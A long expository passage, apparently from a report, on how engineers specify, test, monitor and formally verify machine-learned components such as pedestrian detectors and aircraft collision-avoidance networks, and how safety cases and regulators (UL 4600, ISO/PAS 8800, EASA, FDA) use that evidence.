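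| Requirement for the model's output | Any box drawn around a pedestrian is at most 10 per cent larger in each dimension than the smallest box that would contain them |
| Performance | Locate the pedestrian to within 5 pixels, and identify the presence of anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| Robustness | Do so in the defined range of lighting, and whatever the person's pose relative to the camera |
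| Data | Collect images at all times of day, in sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting, from a camera placed as it will be on the car |

Testers then check the trained model against each requirement, using images that the developers have never seen.

The robustness requirement recovers some of the intent missing from the labelling guide in the earlier example. The guide omitted people who had fallen over, but “whatever the person's pose” covers them. A tester can therefore ask for images of people lying in the road, and the developers can't reply that the guide left them out. Data requirements can also expose omissions. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6 per cent). If someone had written down the balance of patients the model needed, a reviewer could have objected before training began.

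The requirements still need careful wording. A detector that never draws a box satisfies the requirement about boxes, just as thrust reversers that never open satisfied theirs. The accuracy requirement rules out this detector only if "accuracy" means the share of people found. If it means the share of images classified correctly, and 5 per cent of the images contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone scores 0.95 and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. Reviewers can at least find such mistakes by reading the document.

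It is harder to tell whether the numbers are strict enough. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the car works out a pedestrian's distance from where their feet appear in the image. Feet at distance *Z* metres appear

1,000 × 1.5 / *Z* pixels

below the horizon. At 50 metres this is 30 pixels, so an error of 5 pixels puts the pedestrian anywhere from 43 to 60 metres away. At 10 metres the same error is worth only about 30 centimetres. Five pixels may therefore be strict enough near the car and too loose at the distance the original requirement mentions.

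The figure of 0.93 is even harder to interpret, because a detector that finds 93 per cent of the pedestrians in the test images could be missing the rest at random or missing certain people every time. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and taking ten images a second gets about 15 images of a pedestrian as it closes from 50 metres to 26. If the misses are random, the chance that the detector misses the same person in all 15 images is negligible, but if it misses the same 7 per cent of people in every image, the car will fail to brake for 7 people in 100.

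Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking the requirements themselves through expert review or simulation. In the simulation, engineers build a system that obeys the requirements and watch what it does. For the braking car, they could replace the detector with a simple program that knows where every simulated pedestrian is and makes errors as large as the requirements permit. This would show whether the 5-pixel limit is strict enough. The engineers would also have to decide how to distribute the permitted misses, and they might then notice that nobody had specified this.

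Hawkins and colleagues use the term “semantic gap” for the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and its explicit requirements. They think that even a credible set of requirements is very hard to formalise for an open environment.

### If a person can still see the car

Metamorphic tests, such as adding rain to a photograph, require someone to decide how much rain is too much. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this decision on measurements of human vision. Its principle is that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the model's.

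They measured each change with an image-quality score designed to match human perception. A change of 0 means no visible loss of quality, and 1 is the maximum. About 2,000 participants saw original or altered pictures for a fifth of a second each and answered whether they showed a car. For each of eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur and reduced contrast, the researchers estimated the amount of change, *t*, at which people's accuracy fell significantly. The requirement for the model is then

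accuracy on altered images with a change of at most *t* ≥ accuracy on the original images

For frost, *t* was 0.84. A companion requirement concerns whether the model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, and needs no labels.

None of the 13 models they tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some came close. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 99.1 per cent with frost, but it still failed because the requirement permits no fall. The accuracy of another model, tested on small, low-resolution images, fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed.

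This gives testers a defensible limit that doesn't depend on the training data or on a developer's opinion, but they have to measure it again for each kind of image. The limit for frost was 0.61 on the low-resolution images instead of 0.84. A pedestrian detector would also need a new experiment, because the participants looked for cars.

A more serious limitation is that the requirement compares the model with itself. A detector that misses every wheelchair user in both clear weather and frost can satisfy it. Human eyesight is also an imperfect standard for safety. A driver may be unable to see someone in dark clothes on an unlit road, but the designers would still want the car to stop if its sensors could detect that person. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes more generally that this approach does not specifically address how to derive a component's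 requirements from the safety objectives of the whole system.

### Keeping 26 metres clear

Designers can avoid specifying everything a learned component should do by writing a safety envelope for the whole car, with limits that it must never cross. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, express the idea for emergency braking as

*EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*

where *S* is the set of states known to be safe and *EB* is the effect of the braking system. Whenever the car starts in a safe state, the braking system must leave it in one.

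To enforce the envelope, engineers add a runtime monitor, a small conventional program that checks each proposed action before the car carries it out. If the action would break a limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture. Suppose the carmaker has replaced its conventional braking routine with a learned planner, which decides how fast to drive. The monitor's main rule could be that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle. At speed *v*, with reaction time *r* and braking *a*, the car needs

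*v* × *r* + *v*² / 2*a*

metres to stop. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The monitor lets the planner continue while the nearest reported obstacle is farther away than this distance, and otherwise applies the brakes. An engineer can read the whole rule and know what the monitor will do at every speed and distance. The monitor also works for any planner, including a badly trained one, so nobody has to know what rule the planner learned.

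The rule's weakness is in the words “nearest reported obstacle”. The monitor doesn't see the road, and relies on the list of objects that the detector supplies:

| Situation | Distance reported | Monitor's decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 40 metres ahead | 40 metres | Continue | Yes |
| Pedestrian 26.25 metres ahead | 26.25 metres | Brake | Yes |
| Pedestrian 25 metres ahead, with feet placed 5 pixels too high in the image | 27.3 metres | Continue | No |
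| Pedestrian 20 metres ahead, never detected | None | Continue | No |

The error in the third row is within the 5 pixels that the performance requirement permits. The designers can allow for it by making the monitor brake at a reported distance of 28.8 metres. A margin doesn't help in the last row, because the monitor has no distance to compare. It approves the planner's decision to keep driving, and the car hits the pedestrian. A team could verify every line of the monitor without finding a fault, because the monitor does what its specification requires with the input it receives.

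Designers could improve the monitor by making it require evidence that the road is clear, such as lidar reflections from the road surface along the whole 28.8 metres. A person standing in the way would interrupt the reflections, even if no part of the car recognised her as a person. Designers would then be replacing “don't hit pedestrians” with “don't hit anything solid”, which is much easier to specify. The car would also brake needlessly for some harmless things, such as a cloud of steam.

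The detector could also report its uncertainty. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want perception components to output “unknown” when their uncertainty is too high or the conditions they were designed for no longer hold. This helps if the detector is uncertain whether a shape is a person, but not if it wrongly classifies the road as empty with high confidence.

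The envelope also depends on physical assumptions. On a wet road that halves the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 45 metres to stop. If the monitor still starts braking at 26.25 metres, the car will hit the pedestrian at more than 10 metres per second. The designers could assume a wet road at all times, but the car would then have to slow to about 11 metres per second to be able to stop within 26.25 metres.

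Monitors are more convincing where perception is easy. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, described an aircraft collision-avoidance system that had a neural network and a backup planner. Separate software predicted where each plan would take the aircraft and chose between them, and the demonstrations included a deliberately defective network. The system received the other aircraft's position through a standard radio broadcast called ADS-B, which has no equivalent for pedestrians. Rueß and Burton think this kind of engineering suits only a rather small class of systems, in which machine learning adds some capabilities to otherwise conventional automation.

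### Proving what a network will do

A monitor catches bad decisions as they happen. Engineers can also use formal verification to try to prove beforehand that a network has a stated property for every input in some range. Cofer's talk included results from a study by Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) of a network that steers one aircraft away from another.

The network takes eight numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the angle between their headings, and outputs how sharply to turn. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and a reward for returning to its route. The network had already flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. Testing every combination of inputs would be impractical. Even 100 values for each input would give 10¹⁶ combinations, which would take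 more than 300 years to test at a million a second.

The researchers used Marabou, a tool that takes a range of inputs and an unwanted output from the user, and either finds an input in that range that produces the output or proves that none exists. Each neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network's calculation consists of many linear formulas, each of which applies to part of the network's input range. Marabou searches these formulas instead of trying the combinations one by one.

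It accepts only linear conditions, so the researchers had to express “keep your distance” as one. They considered two aircraft at equal speed and exactly 2,000 metres apart, and asked when the next second's turn would bring them closer. For the angles they examined, the turn is acceptable if

*ω* × 1 second ≤ *ψ*

where *ω* is the ordered turn rate in degrees per second, with turns to the right counted as positive, and *ψ* is the other aircraft's heading minus the network's own. If the other aircraft is on the right and flying parallel, *ψ* is zero, so the network must not turn right.

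At every angle they sampled, the researchers found cases in which the network ordered a turn that reduced the distance when it could have maintained it. They also wrote down what a sensible pilot would do in six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, and found that the network could violate these expectations in five. In the sixth, Marabou confirmed the expected behaviour for the whole range of inputs. The researchers suspect that the network got little training at the critical distance because the simulator seldom brought the aircraft there.

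The study shows how a written requirement can expose faults that a flight test didn't reveal. The researchers based the requirement on the system's purpose, so it didn't share the gaps in the training data. Their method finds moments when the network would make a bad decision, but it doesn't show that a real flight would lead to such a moment. They left that question for later work.

Proofs can also show that networks meet their safety requirements. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covers five of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, together with the logic that switches between them. It reports guaranteed safety in every proposed scenario, but people still had to propose the scenarios. Cofer thinks engineers may be able to show that simple networks like these have no unintended behaviour.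 He limits this to networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, and excludes images.

### Why nobody can prove that a detector finds pedestrians

Engineers can easily state in English that the braking car's detector must report a pedestrian whenever an image contains one in the car's path. To prove that the detector does this, they would have to define “contains a pedestrian” in terms of pixels, which they couldn't do when they turned to machine learning.

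Researchers often prove instead that the network gives the same answer for every image whose pixels all differ from those of one photograph, *x*, by at most a small amount *ε*. Hawkins and colleagues observe that a user learns little about how the network behaves in rain from knowing this for a change of 0.06 in pixel values. The proof may not even cover a slight movement of the camera, which can turn pixels at the edge of a coat from dark to light. If the detector misses the wheelchair user in *x*, the proof shows that it also misses her in all the neighbouring images.

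Verification methods are also limited in the size of model they can handle. The National Academies committee reports that the best methods are tested in competitions on datasets of small images, and judges them to be orders of magnitude short of the scale needed for current perception models.

The committee suggests a way around the problem of describing rain. Developers could train a generative model, *G*, to learn how the weather changes a photograph, then prove that

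the detector reports the pedestrian in *G*(*x*, *z*), for every *z* from 0 to 1

where *z* is the heaviness of the rain. This is a much more useful property than one about individual pixels. But the proof applies to the rain that *G* produces, and someone has to check by other means that it resembles real rain. It also starts from a particular photograph, so it doesn't extend to people who look different.

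Cofer asks whether engineers could move from “pixel space” to “scenario space” by describing scenes in a scripting language, in terms of people, vehicles and weather, and generating labelled images from the descriptions. He suggests this as a way to measure how complete a training set is. Such a measure would be valuable, but it would not prove anything about the detector.

Zheng and colleagues propose concentrating proofs on other parts of the system. In their design, perception turns the camera's images into an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships, and engineers apply formal methods to the software that reasons about the list. A written contract specifies the conditions in which the perception component should work and the properties its output should have, such as a limit on position error. Engineers can then try to prove that the car stays within its safety envelope if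 the contract holds. They still need to test whether it holds, which requires a large enough and representative sample of driving conditions.

### A proposed rule about school buses

Someone still has to write the requirements, and much of the information needed is in traffic laws, manuals and accident reports. Foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, can read such documents quickly. Zheng and colleagues think these models could extract requirements from the documents, translate them into a form that software can check, and point out missing assumptions and contradictions. Their proposal is part of a research agenda, so it isn't yet evidence of how many important requirements a model would find.

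The most promising use of a language model here is probably to find missing requirements. Given the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, a model might suggest that the car allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and that it keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. A model trained on thousands of such reports may include people lying in the road even if the company's labelling guide doesn't mention them. Its mistakes are also likely to differ from the annotators', which makes it a useful source of independent requirements.

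Zheng and colleagues insist that the model should be an assistant, not an authority on whether its own proposals are valid. Engineers should check each proposal for correct syntax and consistent types, whether any system could satisfy it, whether it traces to a system requirement, and whether it fits the system's observed behaviour. Software can do much of this work, but a bad rule can pass every check. Suppose a model proposes:

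*Stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out, unless the car is blocking a priority vehicle.*

The rule is well formed, and a car could obey it. It comes from two real requirements, to stop for school buses and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles. It also fits the behaviour of Waymo's cars after the August 2025 release, when some of them drove past stopped school buses for this reason. Checking the rule against observed behaviour therefore counts in its favour, because the system has the same fault as the rule. A lawyer would reject the rule immediately because the law contains no such exception.

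People who know what the designers want therefore have to make the final decision, and their time is limited. If a model proposes 2,000 rules, 40 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 30 of those, ten wrong rules will remain in the requirements. Reviewers may also become less attentive after approving several hundred good proposals in a row.

A simulator could help reviewers by showing them what each rule would make the car do in particular cases. Bennaceur and colleagues generate such cases from a formal grammar, which defines the people, weather and behaviour that a scene may contain. They separate failures in realistic scenes within the operational design domain from failures in scenes outside it, and use the first group to revise the requirements. Their published experiments varied only a few features, though the accompanying software can add others, such as pets. They don't claim that the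 process finds every failure, because it explores only what someone has put in the grammar.

### Does the gap only move?

A sceptic could object that none of these methods closes the gap between what designers want and what testers can confirm. The gap moves from the model to the written requirement, which may be wrong, or to perception, which is still learned. Four faults from earlier examples show how far this is true:

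| Fault | A written rule that covers it | What the check still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The detector ignores people lying in the road | Identify a person in any pose | Test images that include people lying down |
| The car drives around a stopped school bus | Stay stopped while the stop arm is out | Recognising the bus and its stop arm |
| The car fails to brake for someone in a carnival costume | Keep the stopping distance clear of anything solid | A sensor that registers the person |
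| The car expects a woman on a Onewheel to move at walking pace | Use an object's measured speed, whatever it looks like | Detecting her and measuring her speed correctly |

A gap between what the designers intended and what they specified is easier to find and fix in a written requirement. A reviewer can notice that the rule about boxes permits a detector that draws none, and correct the rule in an afternoon, but nobody can find the equivalent mistake by reading a detector's parameters.

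Written rules can also cover situations that nobody has thought of. The rule about solid objects applies to people in costumes, people carrying kayaks and anything else that blocks the road, even though it lists none of them.

The objection is much stronger when the gap is in perception. Every rule in the table depends on the car first detecting something, and a learned component may have to do this. The designers have at least narrowed the remaining question from whether a car drives as intended to how often its sensors miss a solid object within 29 metres. Testers can measure that rate against surveyed positions on a test track or in recorded traffic, without relying on anyone's opinion of good driving. Showing that the rate is very low would still take millions of encounters.

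Premise 2 is therefore too pessimistic about what the car should do once it has detected a pedestrian. Designers can write down much of that intent, enforce some of it with a monitor and sometimes prove that the software follows it. They have made far less progress in writing down what a pedestrian looks like, and still depend on examples for that.

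## How safety cases and regulators use test evidence

Written requirements narrow what testers have to measure, but someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough to put the car on sale. Several standards now have developers support that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The definition in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) also ties the argument to a specified environment, so a case for city streets in rain doesn't cover motorways in snow.

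### A safety case for the braking car

Suppose the carmaker adds a radar to the braking car as a backup for its camera. Its main claim might be that the emergency braking is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 60 kilometres an hour, by day and night, in rain but not snow. Narrower claims would then support that one:

| Claim | Evidence | Does it rest on tests? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
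| The hazard analysis covers the ways the braking could hurt someone | Expert review and accident reports | No | The reviewers have thought of everyone who uses the streets |
| The detector's requirements are strict enough for the car to stop in time | Braking calculations, and simulations with the largest permitted errors | Partly | Real brakes and roads perform as calculated |
| The detector misses at most 1 per cent of each listed group, such as wheelchair users | 300 new images of each group, with no misses | Yes | The images resemble what the camera will see in use |
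| The radar catches nearly everyone the detector misses | Track trials with dummies | Yes | Dummies reflect radar as people do |
| The car brakes whenever either sensor reports someone in its path | Code review and unit tests | Partly | The car runs the code that the engineers reviewed |
| The carmaker will notice if an assumption stops being true | A monitoring plan | No | Someone reads the data and has the authority to act |

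The evidence for the claims about the detector and the radar comes entirely from tests, and each claim depends on an assumption that its own tests can't check. No test supports the first claim, which covers most of what the designers intended. If the reviewers forgot about people lying in the road, the car might hit one even if the detector had passed every test in the table.

A safety case, like testing, therefore doesn't confirm that a system does what its designers intended. Its advantage over test reports alone is that an assessor can see which beliefs about the system the tests leave unsupported and object to a particular one.

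### SMIRK, a published example

Carmakers seldom publish a full safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the machine-learned part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows the AMLAS guidance of Hawkins and colleagues, which calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

SMIRK's radar first finds an object that the car would reach within four seconds. The detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A filter rejects anything too unlike the training images, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The filter is a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures of pedestrians, and it rebuilds unfamiliar shapes badly. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, SMIRK doesn't treat the object as a pedestrian.

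The operational design domain covers only very easy conditions: rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers trained the detector on three simulated pedestrians. Engineers who had not helped develop it then tested it on three others (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) in about 209,000 images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
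|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of images within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections, as a share of images within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

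The detector needed the filter to meet the limit on false detections. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the filter met every requirement, but it may have missed the one in the last row. With the filter, 2.3 per cent of the five-image runs failed. Their written requirement allows 1 per cent to fail, while their results use a limit of 3 per cent. One of the two limits may be a slip.

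The overall figures also understate the harm the filter did. Within 80 metres it cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. According to the published counts, over nine in ten of the added misses were of the construction worker, perhaps because no one in the training images was dressed like him. All of his occurred within 50 metres, where the component missed him in about 8 per cent of images. That exceeds the 7 per cent limit, but the limit applied to all pedestrians together. SMIRK also never rechecks an object it has rejected, so one mistaken rejection could cancel the braking for that person.

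Tests of the whole system were more reassuring. The researchers chose 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK sent the command to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, and the car avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. This still counted as a pass because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. Immediate braking at 8 metres per second squared would have slowed the car to under 4 metres per second, so the brakes apparently took effect far too late.

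Borg and colleagues, who designed SMIRK, avoided one hard problem by narrowing what the system was meant to do. The AMLAS example requires a detector to find people in any pose, but they limited this to upright poses. They say that SMIRK isn't designed for people sitting or lying on the road, and that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. An assessor can therefore accept the safety argument for the simulator but reject it for a real street.

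### Standards for vehicles

UL 4600 is a standard from the American standards body UL for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Koopman was the principal author of its original draft. The most recent edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard covers the ability of such products to perform “safely and as intended”. But a developer can't satisfy it by passing a set test. It defines no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't cover road testing. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard provides criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't prescribe what the case looks like.

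ISO 21448, which classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous, was still a draft when Borg's team began work and became a full standard in 2022. In December 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO issues a PAS (publicly available specification) when it doesn't yet have enough agreement or experience for a full standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive the learned component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, set requirements for the data, and argue that the component meets its safety requirements.

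### Aviation: guidance ahead of rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term “learning assurance” for evidence that a developer controlled the data, training and testing well enough for a model to meet its requirements on new inputs. EASA extends the V model of development into a W, whose middle strokes cover preparing the data, training the model and checking it, before engineers install it on the aircraft's hardware and check it again. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports research on some of the hardest parts of learning assurance, including how to show that data are representative.

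Most of this is still guidance. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. A proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present. EASA has also begun making rules. The first proposal sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply that framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

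The aviation industry's own standard, ED-324, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in America and Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the committee's draft. Around the same time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and the working group's page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

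The Overarching Properties of Intent, Correctness and Innocuity offer another route to approval. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the report, but it isn't FAA policy. The system's three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line.

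Written requirements represent the intended behaviour, so to establish Intent, engineers have to show that the requirements are correct and complete and that the training data suit the expected conditions. For Correctness, they test the network on data not used to develop it. Innocuity is harder to show, because engineers cannot identify the parts of a network that no requirement calls for. The researchers instead require engineers to list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to address each one in the network's requirements or in a later component. The researchers admit that it is hard to prove the list complete.

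One of their safeguards requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This safeguard works only if the networks make different mistakes. The network they considered had an average squared error four to six times as large at night as in other conditions, so darkness could skew the estimates of all three copies in the same direction. Their sample requirement that the network compute the aircraft's angle to the centre line also does not specify how much error is allowed. The researchers offer the safeguard and the requirement only as illustrations, but an approval would depend on such details.

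### Approving changes before they happen

Retraining a medical model can improve it but also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans, and issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, the developer describes the planned changes, their risks and benefits, and the tests that each new version must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

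For example, the maker of a network that detects diabetic eye disease might plan to retrain it for new cameras. The plan could require each version to find at least 90 per cent of cases in 1,000 new photographs from the new camera. It could also require that the detection rate on any camera already in use fall by no more than one percentage point. The maker couldn't release a version that failed either test. Nor could it use the plan to add glaucoma detection, because the device has to keep its intended use.

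The procedure stops a developer from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, but a retrained network could still learn a shortcut that the planned tests miss. In a separate draft from January 2025, the FDA recommends that developers describe how they will monitor performance after release.

| Document | How developers state intended behaviour | What they watch after release |
|---|---|---|
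| UL 4600 | Claims in a safety case, for a defined domain | Indicators tied to those claims |
| ISO 21448 | A specification of the intended function and its known limits | Field reports of new hazardous scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the learned component and its data | Its performance, and changes in its inputs |
| EASA's guidance | Requirements, a concept of operations and an operational design domain | Data showing whether design assumptions still hold |
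| ED-324 | Not final | Not final |
| Paul and colleagues | Requirements that stakeholders accept as correct and complete | Little, since the method mainly covers design. Detecting failures in use is an open question |
| FDA guidance | An intended use, with limits on planned changes | Performance, under the developer's monitoring plan. Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries |

All these approaches use written statements as a proxy for design intent. The developer writes most of these statements, and none of the documents gives a general method for showing that they are complete.

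### Indicators and thresholds

UL 4600 uses the term "safety performance indicator" for a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Koopman attaches a threshold to each indicator and says that crossing it makes the claim false, even if nobody has been hurt.

Take the detector that misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 2 per cent in heavy rain. Suppose its safety case claims an overall miss rate of at most 0.3 per cent. If *s* is the share of encounters with pedestrians that happen in heavy rain, the claim holds only while

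0.1 × (1 − *s*) + 2 × *s* ≤ 0.3

which gives *s* ≤ 0.105. The carmaker can therefore use the share of encounters in heavy rain as an indicator, with a threshold of 10 per cent. It needs only weather records and a count of pedestrians, so it can give a warning before anyone has missed a single person.

That indicator is no help if the 2 per cent figure is wrong. Another could count late detections, such as when the detector reports someone at 15 metres but the recording shows that she was visible at 40. Suppose the safety case allows one late detection in 10,000 encounters, and the fleet has 50,000 encounters a week. Engineers would expect five late detections a week and could set the alarm threshold at ten. If the true rate is one in 10,000, random variation will cause a false alarm about one week in 31. If the true rate is double that, the count has a 54 per cent chance of reaching ten in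 any one week and a 79 per cent chance of doing so in at least one of two weeks. The count omits people the car never detected, so the carmaker also needs radar records, complaints and accident reports.

A threshold is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what to do when the fleet crosses it. The carmaker might switch off the function in rain, or withdraw the cars until its engineers find the cause.

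### How fast to expand

In a staged release, a company starts with a few cars in easy conditions and expands only if the indicators stay within their thresholds. Each stage tests the assumptions on which the next one depends. The rule of three gives a rough guide to how large each stage should be. If the company has driven *n* miles without a serious injury and drives another *m*, the expected number of serious injuries could be as high as

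3 × *m* / *n*

A company that doubles its total mileage in the next stage accepts up to three expected injuries on this pessimistic estimate. If it adds only 10 per cent, it accepts up to 0.3. But growing from one million miles to 100 million takes seven stages of doubling, or nearly 50 stages of 10 per cent. The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same, but a company usually expands to reach new cities, weather or speeds.

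### Who checks the argument?

Developers write safety cases to win approval, so they start from the conclusion and look for support. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had turned the work into a paperwork exercise.

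Defenders reply that this is a reason to have hostile reviewers, not to give up on arguments. Reviewers can look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail, and Paul and colleagues cite researchers who did this for three learned systems. Because SMIRK's documents are public, anyone can find the discrepancy between its limits of 1 and 3 per cent. Commercial developers rarely allow that kind of scrutiny. Even in the SMIRK project, companies were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of which partner contributed what.

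Developers also choose much of their own evidence. SMIRK's 93 per cent target comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The researchers checked it in simulation, but another team could have picked a stricter figure. A fixed government test would remove this freedom, but developers would soon train their detectors to pass it. Regulators could assess the developer's argument and also run their own tests, which the developer hasn't seen. The independent data that Paul and colleagues call for would suit these tests best if the developer's managers had no control over it.

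The objection to learning in the field is partly about fairness. Patients in a drug trial usually consent, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. Pedestrians in the first city to get robotaxis have not consented, and some may never ride in one. Companies can answer that learner drivers also practise on public roads, and that pedestrians will benefit if the cars prove safer. The comparison with learners is weak because a learner's mistake affects one car, while a software fault can affect thousands.

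### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves argued that waiting for automated cars to be nearly perfect would lead to more deaths. An example shows when their argument supports an immediate release and when it supports a cautious one. Suppose human drivers would injure 1,000 people a year in some region, and engineers think a new automated car has an 80 per cent chance of halving that number and a 20 per cent chance of doubling it.

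| Policy | Expected injuries in the first year |
|---|---|
| Wait a year | 1,000 |
| Replace all human driving at once | 800 |
| Replace 5 per cent for two months, then expand or withdraw | About 665 |

Waiting is the worst policy, even though nobody has confirmed that the car is safe. The small trial does best because it exposes few people to harm if the cars are more dangerous and still captures most of the benefit if they are safer. Its two months should also be long enough to tell which is true. The cars would injure about four people in that time if they are safer and about 17 if they are more dangerous, so using a threshold of nine injuries would lead to the wrong conclusion less than 3 per cent of the time in either case.

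Much depends on the 80 per cent chance of a good outcome, which has to come from evidence the developer gathered before release. At 50 per cent, releasing the cars everywhere at once would be worse than waiting, though the small trial would still be better than either. The trial also can't settle whether the cars are deadlier than human drivers, who at American rates would cause only about 0.1 deaths over the same distance. A regulator worried about deaths would still have to rely on the parts of the safety case that no test of that length can support.
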